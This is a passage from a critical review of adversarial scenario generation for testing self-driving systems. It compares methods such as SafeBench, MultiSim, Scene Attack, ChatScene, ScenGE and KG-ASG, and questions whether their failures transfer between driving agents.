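*SafeBench* uses several victims, but only to select scenarios after the search. It takes eight types of dangerous situation from an NHTSA list, with ten routes for each type, and applies four generators, including AdvSim and a rule-based tool from the CARLA simulator. Generators that need a driving system to attack use an SAC agent as the surrogate. *SafeBench* runs every scenario on four agents, DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO, and keeps those in which at least two agents crash. Like Challenger's filter, this selection doesn't guide the search.

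The share of scenarios that passed the filter varied widely by type. The table compares it with the surrogate's own collision rate, averaged here over the four generators. Both are percentages.

| Type of scenario | Surrogate crashed | At least two of four agents crashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person or cyclist in the way while turning | 36 | 41 |
| Person or cyclist in the way on a straight road | 55 | 57 |
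| Right turn | 54 | 73 |
| Other car runs a red light | 69 | 74 |
| Junction without traffic lights | 66 | 75 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 76 | 82 |
| Passing an obstacle by using the oncoming lane | 91 | 99.7 |
| Lane change around a slow car | 56 | 99.7 |

Along with the passing manoeuvres, the lane changes look like the most transferable attacks, probably because these agents are bad at changing lanes. The surrogate crashed in only 56% of the lane changes. In those from CARLA's rule-based tool, it crashed in 32%, while at least two of the four agents crashed every time. Transfer alone can't explain why an attack works on other agents if it often fails on the surrogate.

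Their inputs make this plausible. All four agents received only the distance to the next point on the route, their forward speed, their turning speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead. An agent might not detect a car in the next lane until it was already moving into that lane. All four shared this blind spot, so they were a less varied group than their different learning algorithms suggest.

CARLA's rule-based tool had the highest selection rate of the generators, at 85.5%, compared with 82.1%, 73.1% and 60.1% for the others. SafeBench concludes that the rule-based tool transfers best. That may be true, since the tool tries values on a fixed grid and may fit the surrogate less closely. But the tool's lead over the next generator was small, and a generator that produced very hard traffic for any agent would also have a high selection rate.

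After selection, the four agents crashed in 60% to 83% of the scenarios, but the selection rule alone guarantees an average of at least 50% if the agents repeat their earlier results. The appendix to *SafeBench* provides better evidence, with results for seven more agents that played no part in the selection. These agents had the same four inputs plus either route directions, an overhead picture of the surroundings or a camera image. *SafeBench* also tested them in ordinary versions of the same situations, where the other vehicles weren't attacking.

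The table gives each agent's overall score, which combines ten measures and gives collisions almost half the weight. Higher is better.

| Agent | Extra input | Ordinary traffic | Selected scenarios | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | Directions | 0.752 | 0.569 | 0.183 |
| SAC | Overhead picture | 0.840 | 0.506 | 0.334 |
| SAC | Camera | 0.812 | 0.504 | 0.308 |
| TD3 | Directions | 0.848 | 0.590 | 0.258 |
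| PPO | Directions | 0.628 | 0.518 | 0.110 |
| PPO | Overhead picture | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.037 |
| PPO | Camera | 0.613 | 0.589 | 0.024 |

All seven agents did worse in the selected scenarios, so the set transfers to some extent. But performance fell by an average of 0.28 for the SAC agents and 0.06 for the PPO agents. The surrogate was also an SAC agent, and two of the three SAC agents had drops close to the 0.336 of the SAC agent in the selection pool. Giving an agent a picture of its surroundings made less difference than changing its training algorithm.

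This pattern fits an attack that exploits behaviours common to SAC agents, but the surrogate can't fully explain it, because TD3's scores fell nearly as much. The PPO agents also started with low scores, which had less room to fall. In the selected scenarios, the PPO agents with directions and with a camera drove on average about 15 to 18 metres off the road, so they may often have missed the attacker. That explanation works less well for the PPO agent with the overhead picture, which stayed closer to the road and collided in only 42% of the scenarios. Each row represents a single trained agent, and the researchers report no error bars, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

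### Failures that several simulators agree on

A search can overfit to the simulator as well as to the driving system. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows a lane-keeping system driving the same winding 70-metre road in three simulators. The system leaves its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. A tester who used only BeamNG might blame the driving system for a failure that the simulator caused.

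Their method, MultiSim, applies the many-victim idea to simulators. It keeps the driving system fixed, runs each candidate road in two simulators, and looks for roads on which the system fails in both. Each road gets four scores:

1. how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in one simulator
2. how far it strays in the other
3. how much the two results differ
4. how different the road is from those the search has already stored

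A genetic algorithm favours large deviations, small disagreements and new kinds of road. It ranks one road above another if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, rather than adding the scores together. This rule would keep both scenarios in the braking example, because Scenario 1 is worse for K and Scenario 2 is worse for L and M. The tester then doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst case before the search begins, though with a large pool the rule would rank few scenarios above others.

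Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping systems and checked a sample of the failures in a third simulator that the search hadn't used. They ran each sampled road five times and counted the failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time. SafeBench's selection rule has no held-out check of this kind.

MultiSim searches jointly across simulators. An older method, digital siblings, searches separately in two simulators, runs each set of roads in the other simulator and keeps only the failures that occur in both. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

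The comparison with single-simulator search is biased toward MultiSim, because MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in one more, whereas those from a single simulator had to recur in two. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and by that measure MultiSim's advantage is less consistent. For DAVE-2, an older convolutional network, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as MultiSim's best pair of simulators. For TCP, which combines camera images with a planned path, MultiSim did clearly better when its pair included Udacity.

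The results depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for a transformer-based system, but only 25% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP but 55% for DAVE-2, lower than with BeamNG alone. According to the theory, the paired simulators should differ, and both pairs do, because BeamNG models vehicles as soft bodies that can deform, while Donkey and Udacity model them as rigid. Since both pairs share this difference, it can't explain why one worked so well for DAVE-2 and the other for TCP.

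A joint search isn't always slower to find a valid failure. It was slower for DAVE-2, where the BeamNG and Donkey pair used 40% of the time budget before its first valid failure and single simulators used 22% to 26%. It was faster for TCP, where the BeamNG and Udacity pair used 31% and single simulators used 59% to 80%. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them. A search against several driving systems could save runs in the same way.

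MultiSim supports the idea that searching for agreement between simulators can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't show that this works across driving systems. Simulators running the same driving system may differ in physics or timing, but different driving systems may choose different routes, and then there may be no single scenario that makes them all fail.

### Few searches use a pool of driving systems

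Published work from 2025 and 2026 offers little evidence on this, because recent generators mostly attack one driving system at a time. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* fine-tunes its attacker against specific ego policies so that the attacker learns their weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* and Xiao and colleagues likewise found their attacks by searching against a single planner.

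Some papers test several driving systems but build a separate attack for each one, which is regeneration rather than a many-victim search. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a varied set of driving policies. Its open-loop test runs each policy in the original scene, records its path, builds an attack on that path, and runs the policy again. The test therefore measures how well the generator can fit an attack to each victim. The separate searches in *Evaluation as Evolution* are also regeneration.

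The closest precedent, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), is a little older. It uses several surrogates to make initial estimates of how dangerous each manoeuvre by other traffic would be. Its search then concentrates on the situations where these estimates differ most from those for the vehicle under test, so the test becomes increasingly specific to that vehicle. To build a common test set, the search would instead need to look for dangers on which the surrogates agree.

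AdvSim could provide a direct test by running every candidate on three systems and keeping the fourth as the target. A 75-try search against P3 took 0.06 hours per scene on a GPU. At that rate, the joint search would take about 74 hours for all 409 scenes. If PLT were the target, the joint attack would have to raise its collision rate above 22.2%, the rate for the best transferred attack in the existing matrix. The single-system attacks would also need 225 tries per scene to match the joint search's total number of runs, because a longer search alone might improve transfer.

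## Semantic-level attacks: changing objects and their relations

The other remedy Ding and colleagues suggest is to attack at the semantic level. They cite only the image-warping paper in support, but Wenhao Ding, the survey's lead author, had already led a more relevant experiment. In *Semantically Adversarial Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Guidance*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) rearranged the vehicles around a lidar sensor and tested whether arrangements generated against one perception model also confused others.

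### What counts as a semantic change

A tester can describe a scene as a list of objects, each with a type, position and orientation, plus relations such as "in the left lane" or "behind the van". A semantic-level attack can change this list, but not the values of individual pixels or lidar points. It must also keep the scene sensible, for example by not letting cars overlap.

Repainting a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is a semantic attack because it changes an entry in the list. Adding a faint pattern to the stop sign is not semantic, because the object is still a stop sign in the same place. Warping the image, as stAdv does, also leaves the list unchanged.

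Moving a parked car by a metre is a harder case. The attack is semantic by definition because it changes the car's position. If the car now sticks out into the lane or hides a pedestrian, the driving situation has changed too. If it is still just a car at the kerb, a model that fails only when the car is in the new position may have a quirk as specific as any that a pixel attack exploits.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, found such quirks in the image classifier Inception-v3 by rotating and moving 3D models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles. Turning an object 8° to 10° from a view that the classifier labelled correctly could be enough to produce a wrong label. The definition therefore limits what the attacker can change but doesn't guarantee that the model fails for a meaningful reason.

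Some researchers use "semantic" more loosely. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attacks MapTR, a network that maps lane lines and road edges from camera images. Its program, MIRAGE, converts the images into a diffusion model's compressed representation, uses MapTR's gradient to change that representation, and redraws the images with the road layout held fixed. The new shadows and surface textures cut the number of road edges MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene.

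The attack moves no objects, so it is semantic only if the list also records light and weather. Even then, "wet road" doesn't specify the exact pattern MIRAGE found. The program can steer its changes towards a description such as "a road with shadows", but the attack removed 57.7% of the detections with or without this steering. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on exact pixel values. When two team members roughly copied a pattern in chalk on a closed road, MapTR missed a lane divider it had detected before.

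*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar lidar method that follows a gradient while preserving the geometry of real scenes. The experiment by Ding, Lin and colleagues fits the stricter definition better, because it moves whole vehicles.

### A scene as a tree

Semantically Adversarial Generation (SAG) first learns what ordinary traffic looks like. It stores each scene as a tree with the road at the root. Lane nodes hold properties such as width and direction, and vehicle nodes hold a position and an orientation. Where a region contains several vehicles, a "quad" node divides it into four smaller regions, and an "empty" node marks a region with nothing in it.

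A tree-structured variational autoencoder learns to compress these trees. Its encoder works from the bottom up, combining each node's properties with the information from its children, until the whole scene is reduced to a code z of 32 numbers. The decoder works from the top down to expand the code back into a tree. At each step, a classifier predicts the type of the next node, so different codes can produce different numbers of vehicles.

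Ding, Lin and colleagues trained the model on vehicle positions, roads and lanes from Argoverse, a collection of recorded drives. The model learns to reproduce the node types and properties of these real scenes. Another term in the training objective keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so a random code usually decodes into a plausible scene.

### Searching without breaking the rules

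The search then looks for a scene that solves

x* = arg min L_t(x), subject to L_K(x) ≤ 0

Here x is a scene and t is the victim. L_t(x) measures how well the victim performs on the scene, so the attacker wants it to be low. K is the set of rules, and L_K(x) measures how badly the scene breaks them, with zero meaning that it breaks none.

A node rule concerns a single object, for example that the road has a given width. An edge rule concerns a parent and its children, and has the form

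f₁(A) → f₂(B_j) for every child B_j of A

If statement f₁ is true of node A, then f₂ must be true of all of A's children. In the invented example below, A is a lane and the rule is that vehicles in a lane point in the lane's direction.

| Node | Decoded scene | After applying the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane | Direction 0° | Direction 0° |
| First vehicle in the lane | Heading 0° | Heading 0° |
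| Second vehicle in the lane | Heading 30° | Heading 0° |

The program can't simply keep the corrected tree, because it searches over codes and there may be no code that produces exactly that tree. It therefore alternates between attacking the victim and restoring the rules:

1. It starts from a random code z.
2. It changes z to lower the victim's performance L_t. If the victim's gradient is available, it follows that. Otherwise, it uses a method that needs only the victim's outputs.
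3. It decodes z into a tree x̂ and works down from the root, correcting every node that breaks a rule. The result is the corrected tree x̂′.
4. It moves z so that the decoded tree comes closer to x̂′.
5. It returns to the second step until the computing budget runs out.

The fourth step is called a proximal step:

z′ = arg min over u of [ L_K(D(u), x̂′) + ½‖u − z‖² ]

D is the decoder, u is a candidate code, and z′ is the code the program keeps. L_K now measures the mismatch between the candidate's tree and the corrected tree, counting only the nodes that the rules changed. It is the sum of the squared differences in those nodes' properties and a penalty for wrong node types. The last term, half the squared distance between the candidate and the current code, discourages large moves that would undo the attack.

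Suppose one number in the code, z, sets the second vehicle's heading in units of 10°, so z = 3 gives 30°. The corrected heading is 0, so the program chooses the new value u by minimising u² + ½(u − 3)². The minimum is at u = 1, which turns the vehicle from 30° to 10°. The next attack step may turn it away again. So although the formal objective treats the rules as strict limits, in practice they pull the scene towards sensible traffic without guaranteeing it.

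The second step is slow because it runs the victim. The fourth needs only the decoder, so checking the rules after every attack step adds little time.

The rules can also make the search easier. In a test with coloured boxes on plates, the program had to reproduce a target picture from a random start. The final error was 135.1 without rules and 14.5 with them. However, the researchers based the rules on the target, so the rules already contained part of the answer, such as that boxes on the same plate have the same colour. A tester looking for an unknown failure has no known target to base the rules on.

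### The Scene Attack experiment

Scene Attack applies SAG to four networks that decide which lidar points belong to vehicles. PointNet++ works directly on the points, while SqueezeSegV3 first turns them into a flat image of distances. PolarSeg and Cylinder3D use polar coordinates, but Cylinder3D also divides the space into blocks. All four were trained on SemanticKITTI, a collection of real lidar scans.

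For each candidate scene, the program places 3D models of vehicles according to the tree and simulates a lidar with 64 rows of 2,048 measurements. It then merges the resulting scan with one of a motorway or junction from the CARLA simulator, keeping the shorter of the two distances in each direction. The search uses Bayesian optimisation and doesn't need access to the attacked model's weights.

The road has to match the background, vehicles have to follow the direction of their lane, and they should stay close together but keep some distance between them.

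The researchers compared Scene Attack with two other methods. Point Attack shifts individual lidar points by tiny amounts. Pose Attack moves whole vehicles without using the tree or its rules. It often did about as much damage as Scene Attack but produced overlapping cars.

The victims' score is the intersection over union (IoU) for vehicles:

IoU = points correctly labelled as vehicle / points that are vehicle or that the model labelled as vehicle

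If 100 points belong to vehicles and a model finds 70 of them but also labels 20 background points as vehicle, its IoU is 70/120, or 0.58. A lower score means a more successful attack.

The table gives each target's IoU on scenes generated against another model. The first row is the average for Point Attacks, which ran for 20,000 iterations.

| Scenes generated against | PointNet++ | SqueezeSegV3 | PolarSeg | Cylinder3D |
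| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other models, by Point Attack | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| PointNet++, by Scene Attack | – | 0.768 | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| SqueezeSegV3, by Scene Attack | 0.606 | – | 0.855 | 0.892 |
| PolarSeg, by Scene Attack | 0.528 | 0.753 | – | 0.908 |
| Cylinder3D, by Scene Attack | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.877 | – |

Over the twelve pairs, the average IoU was 0.94 for Point Attack and 0.76 for Scene Attack. Ding, Lin and colleagues conclude that Scene Attack has "strong adversarial transferability".

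The targets clearly performed worse on these scenes, but the table doesn't include each target's baseline IoU on similar scenes before the search. The third rule packs vehicles together, so they hide parts of one another. Simulated cars may also differ from the real scans a network was trained on. Both effects could lower any model's score, even on a scene decoded from a random code.

The results in the table fit this explanation. For any one target, changing the source moved the IoU by at most 0.10, while the targets differed by up to 0.41. A model's performance depended mostly on the model itself and very little on which model the scene was meant to defeat.

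Without a baseline, the transfer gain is very uncertain. In a separate retraining experiment, the four models had IoUs of 0.525, 0.650, 0.851 and 0.862 on SAG scenes, in the order of the table. If those scenes were made for each model, and if the Point Attack row is close to normal performance, the average gains would be about 0.95, 0.66, 0.87 and 0.52, much higher than most of the gains in the AdvSim matrix.

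But a gain near 1 can also mean that the search added little against any model. If PointNet++ had an IoU of 0.56 on crowded scenes from random codes, its own attack would lower that score by 0.035 and attacks borrowed from other models would lower it by 0.013 on average, so the gain would fall from 0.95 to 0.37. The search did lower the scores of the models it targeted as it ran, but there is no matching starting score for the other models.

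Point Attack is also a weak baseline, because it changes the scene far less than Scene Attack does. *SegTrans* (2025) shows that pixel changes can transfer considerably better between image segmentation models when attackers design them to transfer. Pose Attack would be a more useful comparison because it makes the same kind of changes as Scene Attack, but the transfer test doesn't include it. It is therefore unclear whether the tree and its rules improved transfer beyond what moving cars around would achieve.

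### From labelled points to driving

The networks attacked in Scene Attack label points in a single static scene and don't steer or brake. A network might miss half the points on a parked lorry, and the car could still stop in time because the other half are enough to detect an obstacle. The experiment therefore supports the semantic-level conjecture for perception only.

Wang, Song and colleagues went further, although their attack, MIRAGE, is less clearly semantic. They showed the images that MIRAGE had made against MapTR to VAD, an end-to-end planner that the attack hadn't used, and measured how far VAD's planned path moved from its plan for the original images. The table gives the average distance in metres.

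| Attack on MapTR | Aimed at removing road edges | Aimed at adding false ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel changes | 0.460 | 0.435 |
| Roadside patch | 0.464 | 0.442 |
| MIRAGE | 0.538 | 0.454 |

MIRAGE moved VAD's plan the most, but only about 7 cm more than the next attack when removing edges and 1 cm more when adding them. The pixel attack removed 72% of MapTR's detections and the patch attack only 19%, yet both moved VAD's plan by 0.46 m. Much of the deviation may therefore be a general reaction to altered images, not a sign that VAD shares MapTR's weaknesses. Because MIRAGE redraws the whole image, a useful control would be to redraw it without an attack. The test measured open-loop plans, so it can't show whether VAD would have crashed.

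### Do similar training data cause similar failures?

The main theoretical reason to expect semantic attacks to transfer is that driving models learn from similar recordings:

1. Recorded traffic contains some arrangements often and others rarely or never.
2. A model tends to learn the rare arrangements badly.
3. Models trained on similar data therefore have trouble with the same arrangements.
4. A semantic search can only rearrange the scene, so it will tend to find them.

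The last step is the weakest because a search against one model targets whatever that model handles worst, which may be an arrangement that is hard for every model or a fault in that model's own weights. How many of the resulting scenarios transfer depends on the proportion of each.

Suppose a scene's danger score on each driving system is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that system. The parts are independent and normally distributed, and the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. If a search finds a scene that scores s above average on the source system, its expected score on the target system is ρs above average. A scene that scores 2.5 points above average on the source would therefore be expected to score 2 points above average on the target if ρ = 0.8, but only 0.5 points above if ρ = 0.2. In this model, restricting the search to semantic changes improves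 transfer only if it raises ρ.

Alcorn and colleagues found that object poses that fool one network often fool others. They took random poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence and tested other networks on them. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, mislabelled 99.9% and 99.4% of them. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, got 75.5% wrong.

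But in a later experiment, AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of completely random poses, so choosing the ones that fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference. The objects were often upside down or partly out of view, and the classifiers mislabelled nearly all of them. They usually gave different wrong labels, though. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors.

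Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may leave out unusual poses, or that the models may be fragile even near familiar ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, therefore places the experiment on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data. The YOLOv3 result fits both explanations, because people took the photographs in both collections and probably favoured similar views. The failures after an 8° turn fit fragility better, since such a small turn hardly makes a pose unusual.

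Retraining gives some support to the missing-data explanation. Training on SAG scenes raised the IoU of all four lidar models, from 0.525 to 0.766 for PointNet++ and by 0.04 to 0.17 for the others. But training on a model's failures can also fix a fault specific to that model, and the gains may not extend to similar objects. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on unusual poses, its error rate fell to 6.7% for the objects in its training data but was still 89.2% for new objects of the same kinds.

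Models can also fail in the same way because they have components in common. In a black-box test of the road posters from AdvRoad, Wang, He and colleagues found better transfer between detectors with the same backbone or the same method of converting camera images into a top-down view. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports average transfer rates of 0.82 and 0.83 in two settings for adversarial patches, on a scale where a patch scores 1 on its own model. The paper attributes this mainly to how the three models encode images. Patches aren't semantic changes, so shared components may matter more for transfer than the level of the attack.

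Scene Attack shows no such effect. PolarSeg and Cylinder3D represent points in a similar way, yet scenes made for Cylinder3D were the least effective of the three sets against PolarSeg. All four models were trained on the same data, so the experiment can't show whether that data caused their shared failures.

Four models would be enough for a first test, with two designs each trained separately on two collections of recordings. If scenes made for one model transfer better to the other design trained on the same data than to the same design trained on other data, shared data matter more for transfer than shared design. The collections would have to contain different arrangements, for example by leaving all parked lorries out of one.

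Even a clear result would apply only to systems that learn from recordings. A rule-based planner has no training data, so an arrangement that is rare in recordings is hard for it only if its programmers overlooked the case or the traffic leaves it too little room to maneuver.

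## Semantic-level scenarios: describing the danger and fitting it to each car

Scene Attack used static scenes, so timing didn't matter, but in moving traffic an attack may miss a car that arrives slightly early or late. One way to deal with this is to build a scenario in two layers. The upper layer, called a functional scenario, describes the cause of the danger, such as a parked van hiding a pedestrian who then steps into the road. The lower layer turns this into a concrete scenario by setting the numbers, such as where the van stands and when the pedestrian starts to walk.

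To test another car, a tester can either freeze the scenario, keeping every number, or refit it, keeping only the description and searching for new numbers. Refitting regenerates the scenario, so only the frozen version tests whether the scenario transfers.

### One hidden pedestrian and two cars

Suppose cars P and Q both take 1.0 second to react and brake at 8 m/s². P drives at 36 km/h (10 m/s) and Q at 54 km/h (15 m/s). Each starts 60 m from the place where the pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian comes into view 1.5 m from the car's path, walks at 1 m/s, and reaches the path 1.5 seconds later.

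A search against P finds that the pedestrian should come into view 4.5 seconds after the start, when P is 15 m away. P covers 10 m while reacting and needs another 6.25 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. When the tester replays the scenario on Q, there is no collision, because Q reaches the crossing point after 4.0 seconds and the pedestrian appears behind it.

The table compares this fixed timing with two rules that depend on the car.

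| When the pedestrian comes into view | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 s after the start | 15 m away, needs 16.3 m: crash | Already past: no crash |
| When the car is 15 m away | 15 m away, needs 16.3 m: crash | Passes just before the pedestrian reaches its path: no crash |
| When the car is 1.5 s away | 15 m away, needs 16.3 m: crash | 22.5 m away, needs 29.1 m: crash |

Under the last rule, the pedestrian appears to Q after 2.5 seconds instead of 4.5, and Q hits them at about 37 km/h. So the description transfers from P to Q, even though the concrete scenario doesn't.

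The rule works because it scales the distance with the speed v. A car with these reactions needs v + v²/16 metres to stop but has only 1.5v metres, which is too little above 8 m/s (29 km/h). A car that reacted in 0.5 seconds would stop in time at either speed. The refitted scenario therefore tests reactions, whereas Q survived the original only because it arrived early.

Whether a scenario is "frozen" isn't always clear-cut. Under the middle rule, the script is identical for both cars, but the pedestrian starts at a different moment for each.

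### ChatScene: from a sentence to a script

Large language models have made the upper layer much easier to write. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a model to extract the meaning of a scenario into a fixed schema, from which separate code generates the scenario. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses a language model to act out a dangerous interaction, then regenerates the vehicles' paths with a diffusion model.

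An early example is by Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), in *ChatScene*, who used GPT-4 and a programming language for driving scenes called Scenic:

1. The language model writes a description, for instance that the car in front brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches.
2. It splits the description into the attacker's behaviour, the road layout and the attacker's starting position.
3. For each part, a program retrieves the best-matching piece of Scenic code from a library. Zhang and colleagues had found that models asked to write a whole script often produced code that didn't run.
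4. The assembled script runs in the CARLA simulator. It leaves some values open, such as the attacker's speed and how close the ego vehicle must come before the attacker acts, and Scenic draws them at random from a range.
5. After every ten runs, the program narrows each range to one standard deviation either side of the average value in the runs that ended in a collision. If collisions occurred at trigger distances of 8, 10 and 12 m, the next range would be 8 to 12 m.

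The test used the eight types of situation from *SafeBench*, with five descriptions of each and ten routes. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of description and route 50 times, for a total of 20,000 simulations. They used an SAC agent as the surrogate and kept the two worst collisions from each combination, which gave 800 scenes. They then ran these scenes on SAC, PPO and TD3 agents.

All three agents faced the same scripts, but the attacker often waited until the ego vehicle was near, as in the middle row of the pedestrian example. The table shows collision rates in per cent for ChatScene and four older generators, whose scenes an SAC surrogate had also selected.

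| Generator | SAC | PPO | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-to-collide | 64.2 | 36.3 | 74.6 |
| AdvSim | 59.9 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| CARLA's rule-based tool | 72.5 | 57.9 | 72.6 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 81.4 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| ChatScene | 82.5 | 81.1 | 85.6 |

ChatScene and the method in the row above it were almost equally effective on SAC, the surrogate's own type, but they were 50 points apart on PPO. ChatScene's attacks worked on both, but the gap shows that an attack that works on SAC doesn't necessarily work on PPO.

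The description may not be the reason, though, because ChatScene also used five descriptions per situation where the other generators had a single scenario, and it selected its scenes by a different rule. The test also lacks collision rates for the same scenes without an attacker, so the transfer gain is unknown. Equal collision rates on all three agents could mean that the scenarios transfer very well or that the traffic is too hard for agents of this kind.

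Some of the dangers also couldn't affect the agents as described. Three of the five descriptions for a straight road have a pedestrian emerge from behind a bus stop, a parked car or a vending machine. These agents had the same four inputs as the ones *SafeBench* used for its selection. They had no camera or lidar to block, so hiding the pedestrian probably made no difference.

### ScenGE: narrowing the escape space

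Surrounding traffic plays a larger part in ScenGE, a system that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. They published the work at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

The input is a harmless situation, such as the ego vehicle driving across a corner. A program looks up relevant entries in a knowledge base of 27 driving regulations from American, German and Chinese manuals, 100 driving-licence questions with answers, and 14 typical lead-ups to a crash from an NHTSA report. A language model then invents one attacker that breaks the rules in a plausible way, and a template converts the attacker's type, position and behaviour into Scenic code.

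ScenGE next adds ten background vehicles with ordinary paths. It picks the four that seem to matter most to the ego vehicle and the attacker, and alters 60% of each one's path. The optimisation moves these vehicles closer to the ego vehicle, leaving it less room to escape, and into its line of sight to the attacker. Another term keeps their movements smooth.

The line-of-sight term is based on a simple distance. If e, a and b are the positions of the ego vehicle, the attacker and a background vehicle, the background vehicle's distance from the line of sight is

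|(b − e) × (a − e)| / |a − e|

where (x₁, y₁) × (x₂, y₂) means x₁y₂ − y₁x₂. With the ego vehicle at (0, 0), a pedestrian at (20, 5) and a background vehicle at (10, 4), the distance is 30/20.6, or about 1.5 m. Moving the vehicle sideways to (10, 2.5) reduces it to zero, so the vehicle now stands directly in the way. The distance would also be zero if the vehicle stood on the same line beyond the pedestrian, where it hides nothing.

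In the final test, the background vehicles replay their altered paths regardless of how the ego vehicle drives. Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios and report an average collision rate of 82.0% across PPO, SAC and TD3 agents.

They argue that averaging over three agents shows that the challenge is universal rather than a flaw in one agent. The 82% average can't show that, because rates of 100%, 100% and 46% would give the same result.

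The main result is a collision rate 31.96 points higher than the average of five other methods. It is 6.9 points higher than that of ChatScene, the best of the five.

The figures for the other four methods are also puzzling. Liu and colleagues describe generating 800 scenarios with each method, and their collision rates differ from those in the ChatScene paper. But within each type of situation, the difference is nearly always identical for all four methods. All four rates are 39.3 points lower for red-light running and 36.5 points lower for left turns. The pattern holds for 30 of the 32 figures. Separate reruns would be very unlikely to preserve the gaps between four methods to three decimal places, so these may not be fresh measurements. The comparison with ChatScene doesn't show this pattern.

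The experiments that remove one part at a time provide little evidence about the upper layer. The collision rate was 79.4% without the regulations, 77.4% without the licence questions, and 80.5% without the crash types. With 800 scenarios and three agents, chance alone could produce a difference of about two points. Liu and colleagues don't report a version with no knowledge base.

Removing the line-of-sight term lowered the rate to 79.4%. This test follows the ChatScene test, and if its agents had the same four inputs, a blocked view can't explain the drop. Removing the term also changes where the background vehicles end up, which could explain it.

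Liu and colleagues also tested two of the descriptions with a real car on a closed road. They set up a layout similar to the generated one and ran each scenario 15 times at limited speed. The car failed to react in time in 11 of the 15 runs with a hidden pedestrian, and failed to avoid a scooter in 9 of the 15 left turns. A person had to fit the timing to the car, so the runs tested only the description. There were no runs with an ordinary pedestrian or scooter for comparison, so we can't tell how much the generated details contributed to the failures.

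### KG-ASG: adjusting to the car's escape

The researchers behind *KG-ASG* (May 2026) make the division between the layers explicit. They start from nine-second recordings of real traffic, which they rebuild in the MetaDrive simulator. A language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, looks at the most threatening vehicles in the scene and chooses:

- the type of collision to aim for
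- one primary attacker, the only vehicle that may hit the ego vehicle
- up to two support vehicles, which may block its way or press it from behind but not touch it
- where and when the conflict should happen

A separate generator, not the model, produces 32 candidate paths for each attacking vehicle, and the program picks those that fit the plan. It rejects any that leave the road, run a signal or exceed physical limits.

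The lower layer is the revision loop described earlier. In round r, the scenario is

A_r = G(x; u, τ_r, p_r)

The recorded scene x and the plan u stay the same in every round. τ_r is the path the ego vehicle drove in the previous round, and p_r depends on how it escaped. If the ego vehicle braked early, the danger appears later in the next attempt. If it steered away, the attacker blocks more of the space beside it. If the two vehicles missed each other, the program realigns their arrival times.

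The table gives the percentage of 500 scenes that ended in a collision with each of three controllers, before and after refitting. IDM is the car-following rule from earlier tests. The 95% intervals for the increases extend about two to three percentage points either way.

| Controller | First attempt | After up to five retries | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM | 47.4 | 55.4 | 8.0 |
| Cruise | 44.6 | 51.8 | 7.2 |
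| Expert | 39.0 | 53.0 | 14.0 |

The attacks succeeded in 92.6% of scenes against a car that replayed its recorded path. Much of that success disappeared once the car could react, and refitting recovered only a small part of it. Retries also give the generator more chances to find a successful attack. To isolate the effect of the feedback, the researchers would need to give the generator five more attempts without information about how the car escaped.

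Another experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the upper layer. It used the same number of attacking vehicles and candidate paths but no language model, and the attack succeeded in 93.0% of scenes, slightly more often than the full method. In 43.6% of those scenes, several vehicles collided with the ego vehicle, which never happened with the full method. So the plan didn't make attacks more effective, and at most it made the cause of the crash clearer.

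Even that benefit may come mostly from the rules. The full method rejects any scene in which a support vehicle touches the ego vehicle. An intermediate version with the language model but without this rule produced a clean collision with the intended attacker in 68.8% of scenes, compared with 92.2% for the full method. These tests also can't show whether a plan helps an attack transfer, because the ego vehicle replayed a recording.

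### Specifications that fix who may move

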